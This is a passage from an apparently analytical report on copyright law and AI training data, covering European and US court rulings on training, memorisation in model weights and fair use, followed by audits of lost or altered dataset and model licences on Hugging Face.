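A company that follows LAION's link to Kneschke's photograph makes a new copy. That copy isn't lawful just because LAION's was, and the company can't use section 60d unless it qualifies as a research organisation. Otherwise, in Germany, it would have to rely on section 44b, which requires lawful access and no valid opt-out at the time of the download. If the agency had added a machine-readable ban in early 2022, a company relying on section 44b could not lawfully have copied the photograph that summer, though LAION's 2021 copy would have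 remained lawful.

This assumes that training counts as text and data mining, which is disputed in Europe. In LG München I (2025), the Munich Regional Court held on 11 November 2025 that section 44b covers copying to assemble training data but not copying during training, because that copying does more than prepare for an analysis. Almost a year later, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU Court of Justice, reached the opposite conclusion. An Advocate General gives the judges an independent recommendation before they rule, and they often follow it.

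Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 concerns *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, says Google used its articles to train the chatbot Gemini and reproduced them in answers. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) gives his reasons for advising the judges not to answer the questions about training. Nothing shows that Google trained on these articles, and the special right of press publishers that the company invokes covers only the online use of their publications, which does not include training.

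Advocate General Szpunar answered the hypothetical questions anyway, for completeness. In his view, training involves copying, but the mining exception generally permits it. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists his two conditions. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. He accepts robots.txt, a file in which a website gives instructions to crawlers, and thinks that even a sentence in the terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. On that point he is close to the Hamburg appeal court. But he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) that some of his views on these questions are provisional.

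Stable Diffusion raises an earlier problem, because national copyright laws apply to copying on a country's own territory and the processors that trained the model were in the United States. A German court applying section 44b could do little about copies made in Virginia, where US fair use law applies. In response, the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs and to publish a summary of the training data. The Act's preamble extends the policy requirement to models trained elsewhere. This duty fits the new-terms view. It falls on the company when it enters the market, and regulators enforce it, so a photographer does not have to prove where the copying took place.

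### Whether the model contains copies

If the weights contain a copy of a work, the place of training matters less, because the company makes or imports another copy wherever it installs the model. Two courts ruled on whether weights contain such copies within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite conclusions.

In Munich, the collecting society GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court, LG München I, concluded that the model had memorised them and that memorisation is reproduction. It held that it was enough for the text to be physically fixed in the model and indirectly perceptible. The court did not require a separate file inside the model, since a work can be fixed even when it is broken up among the parameters. Mondaq's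 *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a finding that the probabilities of the words and word fragments in the memorised passages were often close to 100%.

OpenAI invoked the text and data mining exception. The court rejected this defence because a copy that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis. The court also distinguished the first Hamburg judgment, which concerned only creating a dataset. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court (6 U 3662/25 e).

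In the English case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the stock photo company Getty said that Stability AI had used millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore did not have to decide whether training infringes British copyright, or whether any exception applies. Getty still claimed that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy", namely the model's weights.

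On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's claim that the weights of Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy. Getty argued that making the weights had required copying its pictures and that this was enough. It did not claim that the weights stored the pictures. The judge agreed that something intangible, such as software on a server, can be an infringing copy, but she held that it must be a copy or have contained one at some time, and the weights had never contained one. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, because early versions of the model sometimes generated its watermark.

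The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich case concerned lyrics that the model could reproduce, whereas neither side in the London case claimed that the model, Stable Diffusion, stored pictures. Stable Diffusion has memorised a few pictures, however. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred near-copies of training pictures from it, focusing on 350,000 of those that appeared most often in the data. The owner of one of the copied pictures would have a better case than Getty had. For an ordinary photograph that appears once among billions, like most of those in LAION's dataset, the English result seems more likely in both countries.

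The difference still matters to a company that receives finished weights from a university. Under the English reasoning, the company may import the weights however the researchers obtained their data, provided the weights contain no copies of it. Under the Munich reasoning, the company makes unlawful copies of whatever the model has memorised, and cannot use the researchers' purpose as a defence. Getty has since taken its argument to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

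### Output

The mining exceptions don't cover the pictures that customers generate, because they apply to copies made for analysis, not to copies delivered to the public. Kneschke can object to a picture that recognisably reproduces his photograph, as he could to any other unlicensed copy, but generally not to one that only shows the same kind of subject in a similar style.

The company is usually responsible for the output. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for the lyrics because OpenAI controls the model. A user who provokes a copy can become responsible instead, but simply asking for a song's lyrics isn't enough. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if reusing articles is part of its business model or it has taken no credible measures to prevent such reuse.

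His test for the answers themselves protects an article's wording but not its facts. An answer infringes the press publishers' right if it reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot got the article by evading a paywall or similar barrier. The Hungarian publisher's claim may fail this test. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's only example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included the measurements of a pool that the article had never mentioned.

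### What would settle the question

Only the EU Court of Justice can answer the questions about training for the whole Union, and it may not do so in *Like Company*. If the judges follow Szpunar, they will rule on chatbot answers and leave the training questions aside. They have begun deliberating but have not set a date for judgment.

The Federal Court of Justice could settle less than photographers and developers hope, because it can uphold the Hamburg judgment on section 60d alone. That would confirm that a nonprofit may build an open dataset even if companies use it, but would leave the companies' own position undecided. If it refers the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the most useful question for the laundering dispute would be how much money or computing power a company can provide, or how much early access it can receive, before its influence becomes decisive.

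*GEMA v. OpenAI* is better suited to settling the remaining questions, because the claimant has shown that the model learned specific works and the courts disagree about both the training and the copies in the weights. The Munich court, or the Federal Court on a further appeal, could ask the Court of Justice whether Article 4 covers a copy that outlasts the analysis. If it does, the opt-out would be copyright owners' main protection against training in the EU; otherwise, developers would have to license works that their models memorise or find a way to remove them.

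A ruling by the EU Court of Justice would not bind British courts. The Court of Appeal can decide whether model weights that contain no copies of works may still be an infringing copy, but Getty dropped its training claim, so no British court has ruled on whether training infringes copyright. Settling that question would take either a claimant with proof of training on British servers or an Act of Parliament.

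## Research copying and commercial training under US fair use

The United States, where Stable Diffusion's training took place, has no separate exception for text and data mining. University researchers and companies there rely on the same defence, fair use, and usually learn whether they qualify only after someone sues. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act gives research as an example of a purpose that can be fair, along with criticism, news reporting and teaching. But copying for research is not automatically fair, and a judge must still weigh four factors.

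### Where a research purpose counts

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education. Under this factor, judges also consider whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character and doesn't merely replace the original. The second factor is the nature of the copyrighted work. A novel, for example, gets more protection than a factual report. The third is how much of the work the user copied, and the fourth is the effect on the work's potential market or value.

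A research purpose helps most under the first factor. It can also help under the third, because some analysis needs whole works, and under the fourth, because a scientific paper about a million novels doesn't compete with the novels. But a research purpose isn't certain to help under any of these factors. In 1994 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, ruled against the oil company Texaco because one of its scientists had photocopied journal articles for his files. His research served a business, and publishers already had a system for selling permission to photocopy.

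A fair use defence covers a particular use of a work and doesn't pass to the next person who uses the copy. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the US Supreme Court explained that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. So a company that downloads a university's dataset has to establish its own defence, as it would in Germany. The same applies when a lab turns its old research files into a product, because each training run makes new copies. Fair use is a defence only to copyright infringement, so a developer accused of breaking a software licence by training on code may need a different defence.

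The closest appeals court ruling involved a handover in the opposite direction, from a company to nonprofits. Google scanned more than 20 million library books for a search engine and gave the libraries digital copies. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that both the scanning and the handover were lawful. The judges said that a library that misused its copy could be liable, and that Google might then share the liability, but nobody had shown that such misuse was likely. By that reasoning, a university that supplies copies to a company is fairly safe unless it knows or intends that the company will infringe.

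### The Copyright Office on data laundering

The most detailed official treatment is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of how developers train generative AI. In 2023 the office had asked about research datasets that end up in products, and it received sharply different answers. Record companies complained that the AI industry deliberately separates data collection from training. The American Intellectual Property Law Association replied that the source of a project's money plays no meaningful role in fair use. A trade body for picture agencies, whose members want to be paid when their pictures are used for training, agreed that funding shouldn't matter much, since technology companies pay for a great deal of research.

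The office treated making and distributing a dataset, copying it for training, and copying and distributing the weights as separate acts. Different organisations may carry out these acts, and each act may or may not be commercial. But the office added that "the financial relationships between the actors are relevant" to whether a transfer hides a commercial benefit and amounts to data laundering.

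An organisation's legal form doesn't determine whether its use of copyrighted material is commercial. A company that trains a model to test a new method, publishes a paper and gives away the weights may be too far from any profit for the use to count as commercial. A charity that sells subscriptions to its dataset is acting commercially, whatever its mission. A company that gives away weights may still be acting commercially if it also uses them in its own paid products or requires its largest users to buy a licence.

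Meta's Make-A-Video fit the first of these examples quite well at launch, but would have stopped fitting once Meta sold it. Stability AI was in a weaker position from the start because it was both sponsor and seller.

The U.S. Copyright Office considers non-commercial research that can't reproduce the works likely to be fair use. It considers copying from pirate sites to generate competing content unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available. It says that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not decide the case. It did not say how much funding is too much, or whether a sponsor's profits could make a nonprofit's own copying commercial. Its approach therefore matches the separate-acts view, except that, as in the continuity view, a judge may consider how money flows from one act to the next.

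Courts don't have to follow this advice, which the office issued only as a "pre-publication" version. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025) notes that the advice appeared less than a day after President Trump fired the Librarian of Congress and a day before he fired Shira Perlmutter, who ran the office.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: training and the pirated library

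Six weeks later a federal judge in San Francisco, William Alsup, ruled in a case against Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Some came from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 books that an independent programmer had put online in 2020 so that people outside the big labs could train language models. Most came from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept everything in a central library and trained its models on selections from it.

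Three authors sued. On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled separately on what Anthropic had done with the books:

- **Training** was fair use, and "exceedingly transformative". The authors didn't claim that Claude had given its users copies of their books, and Alsup said that such a claim would have made it a different case.
- **Scanning the purchased books** was fair use, because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with one digital copy and didn't pass it on.
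- **Keeping the pirated books** in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic planned to "store everything forever", including books it had decided not to train on.

Anthropic argued that the library served the later training. Alsup replied that someone who takes a book from a pirate site has already infringed, and that a good use afterwards doesn't cure the infringement. He wrote in his order that nobody can take any textbook they like just by declaring a research purpose. The same reasoning would apply to a university research group that builds a collection from a pirate library, even if it never sold anything.

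The ruling strongly supports the separate-acts view, because it found the training lawful despite the pirated source, without excusing the piracy. On this reasoning, a company that buys books could train a commercial model on them without any author's permission. Mills (2026) concludes in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that a developer may have a defence for processing a work but none for how it obtained it. Canadian news publishers challenged how Anthropic obtained their work in an October 2026 lawsuit, alleging that it evaded technical barriers on their sites.

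Anthropic settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion before a trial on damages. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and rejected objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The list of eligible works had 482,460 entries, which works out to about $3,109 per book before fees. Lawyers' fees of $101 million, reported in Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, reduce this to roughly $2,900 before other costs, and many authors share that with a publisher.

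US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages for the books Anthropic paid for could in theory have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum, or 2% of the maximum. It downloaded over seven million files but paid for fewer than half a million works, partly because of duplicates and partly because the class included only books with a timely US copyright registration. The class excluded Books3, the one collection released for open development.

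Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, as 650 KENI's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports, but it may keep its models. The payment compensates owners for past downloads and gives Anthropic no licence for future training, although it can look like an example of the new-terms view because a company is paying owners once it has a product.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*: harm to the market

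Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge on the same court, decided a similar case brought by 13 authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman. Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Like Alsup, Chhabria found the training highly transformative and ruled for the developer, but he disagreed with Alsup on almost every other point relevant here.

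Because Meta downloaded the books to train on them, Chhabria judged the downloads in light of that purpose rather than separately, and found them to be fair use too. He also treated the use as commercial even though Meta gives Llama away, because Meta expected to earn enormous sums from generative AI.

Chhabria considered the fourth factor, market harm, usually the most important, and he examined three kinds. A model might reproduce the books, but the authors' own expert couldn't get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any of them. The authors might lose fees for licensing their books as training data, but he thought this argument circular, because every fair use deprives an owner of a fee they would like to charge. The third kind was dilution, in which a model that can write large numbers of romances or thrillers may reduce sales of books by people, even if it never copies a sentence.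 Chhabria thought this argument could win many cases, but the authors had hardly made it and had offered no meaningful evidence for it. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that his ruling affected only these 13 authors.

The move from research to product matters under the dilution theory in a way it does not under *Bartz*, because a model might flood the market for books once it is offered as a cheap public service, but not while it stays in a laboratory. However, the copying takes place during training, and the harm comes after release. If the weights contain no copies of the books, releasing them involves no new copying to sue over, so a judge would have to ask what harm was foreseeable at the time of training. Section 107 refers to the "potential market", which gives judges room to do so. A good-faith research project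 that somebody commercialises years later would be a hard case.

*Kadrey* therefore gives some support to each side. Chhabria tied the download to its final purpose, which is closer to the continuity view, though in this case the link helped the company. He was closer to the new-terms view on payment, writing that developers will find a way to pay for copyrighted works if they need them as badly as they say.

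### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* on appeal

The first appeals court to rule on AI training has been less generous to the developer. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence after entering an IBM competition with an idea for answering legal questions by computer. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross trained its search engine on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. To write the questions quickly, the drafters drew on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw. Ross's program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

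On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use wasn't fair. Ross never showed the headnotes to customers, and its program could return only passages from public court opinions. The court regarded the training as an intermediate step towards a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Ross had advertised against Westlaw by name, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

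The court also counted harm to the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text, which barely existed. Mills quotes its finding that this market "is rapidly developing", based partly on Thomson Reuters' use of headnotes to train its own products. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost fees from licensing works for training. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, every new licensing deal, such as Shutterstock's with Meta, will make unlicensed training harder to defend.

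Ross's student origins didn't affect the result, which fits the separate-acts view, because the court judged what Ross did as a company. But the judges also refused to accept Ross's description of training as a harmless stage with a purpose of its own. They didn't decide the question most relevant to laundering, which is whether a company is responsible for copying done by someone else. Ross had a contractor, LegalEase, do the copying, much as a company might leave it to a university, but on appeal Ross didn't dispute that it was responsible for LegalEase's acts. A university that chooses its own project would be much harder to treat as a company's agent.

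Copyright owners and their critics disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. The Copyright Alliance's view is in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's system wasn't generative, that headnotes are not very creative and that Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters.

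In April 2026, the same court had found that UpCodes, an online service, was probably making fair use of technical standards that form part of building codes, even though it republished them word for word. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the owner of the standards had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market. So a commercial purpose alone doesn't defeat the defence in the Third Circuit, and the proof of competition probably counted more against Ross than its commercial purpose did. Under the normal deadline, Ross has until 28 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear its case.

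### Two cases that begin with research datasets

*Andersen v. Stability AI* comes closest to the chain Baio complained about. In January 2023 the illustrator Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, which all offered image generators, over training on pictures from LAION's dataset. They later added Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go forward. He decided only that they were plausible and left fair use for later.

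Orrick gave weight to a boast by Stability AI's then chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. The artists use the boast to argue that the model is itself a copy. That argument would also apply to a company such as DeviantArt, which they accuse of building a service on a finished model, not of gathering the pictures. If they prove that the model is a copy, a company that only receives finished weights would face the same risk as under the Munich ruling on song lyrics. The boast is weak evidence on its own, since a two-gigabyte file could not store billions of pictures in full.

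The authors' case against OpenAI, which a New York court is hearing together with newspapers' claims, concerns one organisation's move from nonprofit research to commercial products. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit in 2018, when it trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, about 7,000 self-published books that researchers in Toronto and at MIT had collected for academic work. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, for which it had used two larger collections, called Books1 and Books2. It never published these collections, and the authors say they came from Library Genesis.

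OpenAI deleted the two collections in 2022 and at first said it did so because it no longer used them. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI said it would appeal. The messages could matter because damages are much higher if a company knew it was infringing.

OpenAI's nonprofit origins probably won't help it much. The U.S. Copyright Office would ask what each use was for, and selling access to GPT-3 was a commercial use. Under Alsup's approach, the downloads would need their own justification, so the best evidence would be evidence of what the staff intended at the time. If they planned only research, the first factor would favour OpenAI, but that wouldn't explain why it had to take the books from a pirate site. Mills wrote in late October 2026 that the cases testing generative AI directly were still under way.

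### Apple's OpenELM and proof of separation

Apple says it kept a research model out of its products. In April 2024 it released OpenELM, a family of small language models, along with the training code and a list of the training datasets. These included the Pile, a large text collection from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, and parts of two others, RedPajama and Ai2's Dolma. That July the news site Proof News reported that the Pile contained subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos, taken without the creators' permission. Apple responded that it had made OpenELM only for research and that the model didn't power any of its AI features, including Apple Intelligence, the AI tools on its phones and computers.

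If Apple's statement is true, OpenELM resembles the Copyright Office's example of a company doing research that is not directly tied to profit. But the statement was about the model, and a dataset used to train a research model can also be used to train a commercial one. Apple's description of the models behind Apple Intelligence lists licensed material, pages from its web crawler and "publicly-available or open-sourced datasets", without naming the datasets. Two authors, Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson, sued Apple in September 2025 over both OpenELM and the Apple Intelligence models. They pointed out that RedPajama contained Books3.

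Apple could support its claim with records that are hard to fake afterwards. A list of every file used to train the product models, with a digital fingerprint for each, would show whether any came from the research corpus. Training logs would show whether a product model started from OpenELM's weights or was trained on text that OpenELM generated. Storage and access logs would show which teams could open the corpus and whether someone copied it elsewhere. If Apple deletes the files, it should keep the fingerprints. Without them, as the dispute over OpenAI's collections shows, nobody can check what it deleted.

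Outsiders can test much less. If a product model reproduces long passages from an obscure book in Books3, that is good evidence of a leak, although the text could have come from another source. Failure to reproduce them proves little, since models can't reproduce most of their training text. These records also wouldn't show what Apple's engineers learned from OpenELM about which mix of data works best. That knowledge may be the most valuable thing the research produced, but copyright doesn't protect it, so using it in a product wouldn't break the legal separation.

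Even if Apple kept OpenELM completely separate from its commercial products, it would still have to defend OpenELM itself. The research purpose would help Apple defend the training as fair use, but on Judge Alsup's reasoning it wouldn't excuse keeping pirated books.

### Which appeal would settle the point

No US appeals court has decided whether a company can rely on a nonprofit's research purpose when it trains a product on the nonprofit's dataset. *Bartz* won't produce that ruling, because the appeal Law360 reports was brought by two law firms and concerns only their exclusion from the fees. An appeal in *Kadrey* could settle whether a download's purpose is judged separately from that of the later training, which would matter to any lab that collects data first and trains on it later. But Meta did its own downloading, so the case doesn't raise the question of relying on someone else's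 research purpose.

A decision in *Andersen* by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, would come closest. The case involves a nonprofit dataset, a company accused of funding it and other companies that used the finished model. A Second Circuit decision in the OpenAI case would be more useful to a lab that commercialises its own research, and the judges there would also have to apply their court's earlier rulings on Texaco and Google. Each decision would bind only the courts in its region, and if the two disagreed, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take up the question. Either case could also settle before an appeals court rules, because damages of up to $150,000 per work give a developer that expects to lose good reason to pay early.

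## What audits find about lost and altered dataset licences

Most developers who download a dataset check the licence label on the hosting site rather than ask a lawyer what they may do with it, and the label can be wrong. For example, an account on Hugging Face posted a copy of WebVid with a software licence attached, although the Oxford group had offered its file only for non-commercial research. Since 2023 several research groups have checked such labels in bulk. The alarming figures they report combine different faults, and in many cases nobody removed a restriction.

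### How an audit works

An auditor traces a dataset to its sources, which may be web pages, older datasets or text generated by an AI model. The auditor then compares the original terms of each source with the licence listed on the site that hosts the dataset.

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced dataset licences largely by hand. For each dataset, they collected the licence statements from Hugging Face, GitHub, Papers with Code and the research paper. They accepted a licence only if the dataset's creators had applied it to the data and not just to the accompanying code. They then recorded whether it allowed commercial use, required credit or had a share-alike condition. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest one.

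Other audits use software to follow datasets into models and applications, because there are so many of them. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) linked datasets to models through a field on Hugging Face where publishers can list their training data. They searched GitHub for Python code that names each model, and checked that the code loads the model rather than only mentioning it in a comment. They then used a program called ScanCode to look for licences in the files.

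This method works only if the publisher has filled in the field, and just 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face had an entry. Publishers who disclose their data may be more careful about licences than others, or may have less to hide, so nobody knows how well the results apply to the other models.

### The Alpaca dataset

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, a language model that follows written instructions, and its 52,000 training examples. The group had generated the examples with OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 and used them to fine-tune a version of Meta's LLaMA. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) prohibited commercial use because LLaMA had a non-commercial licence, OpenAI's terms forbade using its model to develop competitors, and the group had not yet designed adequate safety measures. The group treated LLaMA's restriction as carrying over to Alpaca,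 writing that "we necessarily inherit this decision".

Stanford Alpaca's project page put the dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0, a licence that requires credit and forbids commercial use. According to the page, people should also use models trained on the data only for research.

Copies of Stanford's Alpaca dataset and models derived from it soon appeared on Hugging Face under looser licences, including alpaca-cleaned, an edited version of the dataset, and Flan-Alpaca, a family of models trained on the examples. If a company found alpaca-cleaned labelled for commercial use, an auditor would trace it back to Stanford, find the non-commercial licence, and learn from Stanford's announcement that OpenAI's terms were also involved. Whoever edited the examples may own the corrections, but could not relax Stanford's terms for the rest.

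An auditor can show that a licence label is wrong without showing that anyone who relied on it broke the law. Flan-Alpaca builds on a Google model instead of LLaMA, so Meta's licence, one of Stanford's three reasons, does not apply to it. OpenAI's terms are a contract with its customers, and a company that downloads the examples from Hugging Face may never have agreed to them. Stanford's own licence has force only if Stanford owns copyright in text that a machine wrote, which is uncertain. Whether such a licence could bind a trained model at all is a separate dispute.

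### No licence stated

Mahari and colleagues audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections, including Alpaca, that are used to fine-tune language models. Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and GitHub for 72%. The auditors found licence terms elsewhere for 894 of the 1,289 datasets without a label on Hugging Face. They found no licence for about 31% of the full sample.

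Researchers disagree about what a developer may do with a dataset that has no licence. Mahari and colleagues argue that its creators have imposed no conditions, so a developer can often treat it as commercially usable, depending on the country and the developer's tolerance for risk. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that the creators keep all their rights. This stricter reading is closer to copyright law, which protects a work whether or not it has a notice.

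The 2026 audit traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. The most popular tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model was trained on an unlicensed dataset.

Counting chains also gives popular models great weight. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 listed training datasets, and 1,656 applications use it. Each combination of dataset and application counts as a separate chain, so this model alone could produce 34,776 chains, about 15% of the total.

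Some datasets recorded as having an unknown licence do have terms of use. The auditors counted both blank licence fields and vague labels such as "other" as unknown. They cite ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, as a dataset that declares no licence, but its terms of access limit researchers to non-commercial research and education. For a company that wants to build a product, an unrecorded restriction like this is a bigger problem than the lack of a stated licence.

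### A looser licence stated

The clearest case of a lost restriction is a non-commercial dataset labelled as allowing commercial use. Mahari and colleagues found 432 datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use. On Hugging Face, 122 of these had a label that wrongly allowed commercial use, which is 28% of the restricted datasets and 7% of the whole sample. Another 217 had no label, and the remaining 93 had a label that mentioned some restriction.

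The study's best-known figures are much higher because they count more kinds of cases. It reports that Hugging Face labels were too permissive in 27% of cases, but this includes the 217 restricted datasets with no label and another 164 that had a commercial label but no author licence that the auditors could find. The summary also reports error rates of over 50%. Of the 569 datasets that had any label on Hugging Face, 54% were in a different category from the one the auditors chose, and for more than half of these the auditors had found no licence.

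*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and to the terms of the websites and AI models that the data came from. Between 25% and 33% of the datasets in each medium had a non-commercial licence. By quantity, however, 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video came from datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. For most of the material, the dataset's own licence was permissive or missing even though a source had such a restriction.

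These percentages measure how much of the material carries any restriction, not how often somebody changed a licence. A dataset counted as restricted if even one of its sources was, and a few very large datasets can dominate a total measured in words or hours. The text restrictions often came from AI companies' terms, as with Alpaca. About 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site even if the uploader chose an open licence for the video. A research exception may override a website's terms.

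Licences can change again when developers fine-tune one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models from Hugging Face. The licence changed in 15% of the 320,065 links between a parent model and a fine-tuned version. Developers who changed Google's Gemma licence, which prohibits some uses, most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such prohibitions.

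The researchers also arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fits the changes, and 84% of the changes follow it. In this order, MIT comes before the Llama 3.3 licence and a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. A change from MIT to either of them would follow the order but tighten the terms, so the 84% is not the share of changes that loosened them. Some licences let people release their own versions on other terms, so a change is not necessarily a breach.

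*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the loss of licence terms between models and the applications that use them, which it calls licence drift. The researchers had metadata for 1.6 million models but traced only popular ones into GitHub projects. In 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications, the two licences conflicted, nearly always because the model's was restrictive and the application's permissive. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's, and the application had a permissive one.

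The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how one reads the AI-specific licences. The researchers took them to require that an application include the model's terms, even if its own code has a different licence. When they instead applied the European Union's compatibility rules, designed for ordinary software, the rate fell to 3.2%. Those rules miss the use restrictions found only in AI licences, so the lower figure is not more accurate.

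But the high figure probably overstates the problem too. The researchers found applications by searching for code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name. Such code usually downloads the model from Hugging Face, where anyone can still read the original licence, and the MIT licence on a programmer's own code need not apply to the model. The Gemma licence, as Laufer and colleagues quote it, requires giving "all third party recipients" of the model a copy of the terms. A programmer who publishes only code that downloads Gemma has arguably not given anyone the model, so the duty is much clearer for one who packages the weights with an application.

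*Don't Trust the Label* finds that most of the loss happens earlier, between dataset and model. Of its 87,639 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a known licence, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence along the way. Permissive licences survived to the application 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for share-alike licences. The result probably differs from the 2025 one because the later audit could include only models with listed training data, which leaves out many models with AI-specific licences, such as Llama.

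### A permissive licence without its notices

Three of the most common permissive licences, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause, let people redistribute a work only if they include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. Jewitt and colleagues call it "permissive-washing" when a work is labelled permissive but lacks the documents that should come with that label.

The audit started with 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application, and selected the 28,724 in which every component had one of these three licences. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models contained both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organisations did no better. In the sample's 15 most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, only 7 of 462 datasets and models had both the text and the notice. Even when a model had both, the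 application kept the model's notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases.

The search could miss notices that someone had reworded or put in an unusual place. In 93.6% of the 1,089 projects checked, it found at least some of the licences that a full scan detected, so this error is far too small to explain the result.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without the licence text and notices may fall outside the licence and become infringement. This seems too pessimistic when the owner chose the label. Anthropic, for instance, released hh-rlhf, a dataset of human judgements about chatbot answers, with an MIT label but no licence text. A user could reasonably cite the label as proof of permission, and Anthropic could hardly object to the absence of a notice it never supplied. Missing documents matter more when the uploader is not the owner, because nothing then shows who gave permission, or when someone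 deletes a notice the owner provided. Neither fault by itself means that a non-commercial work has entered a product.

### Why the figures cannot be combined

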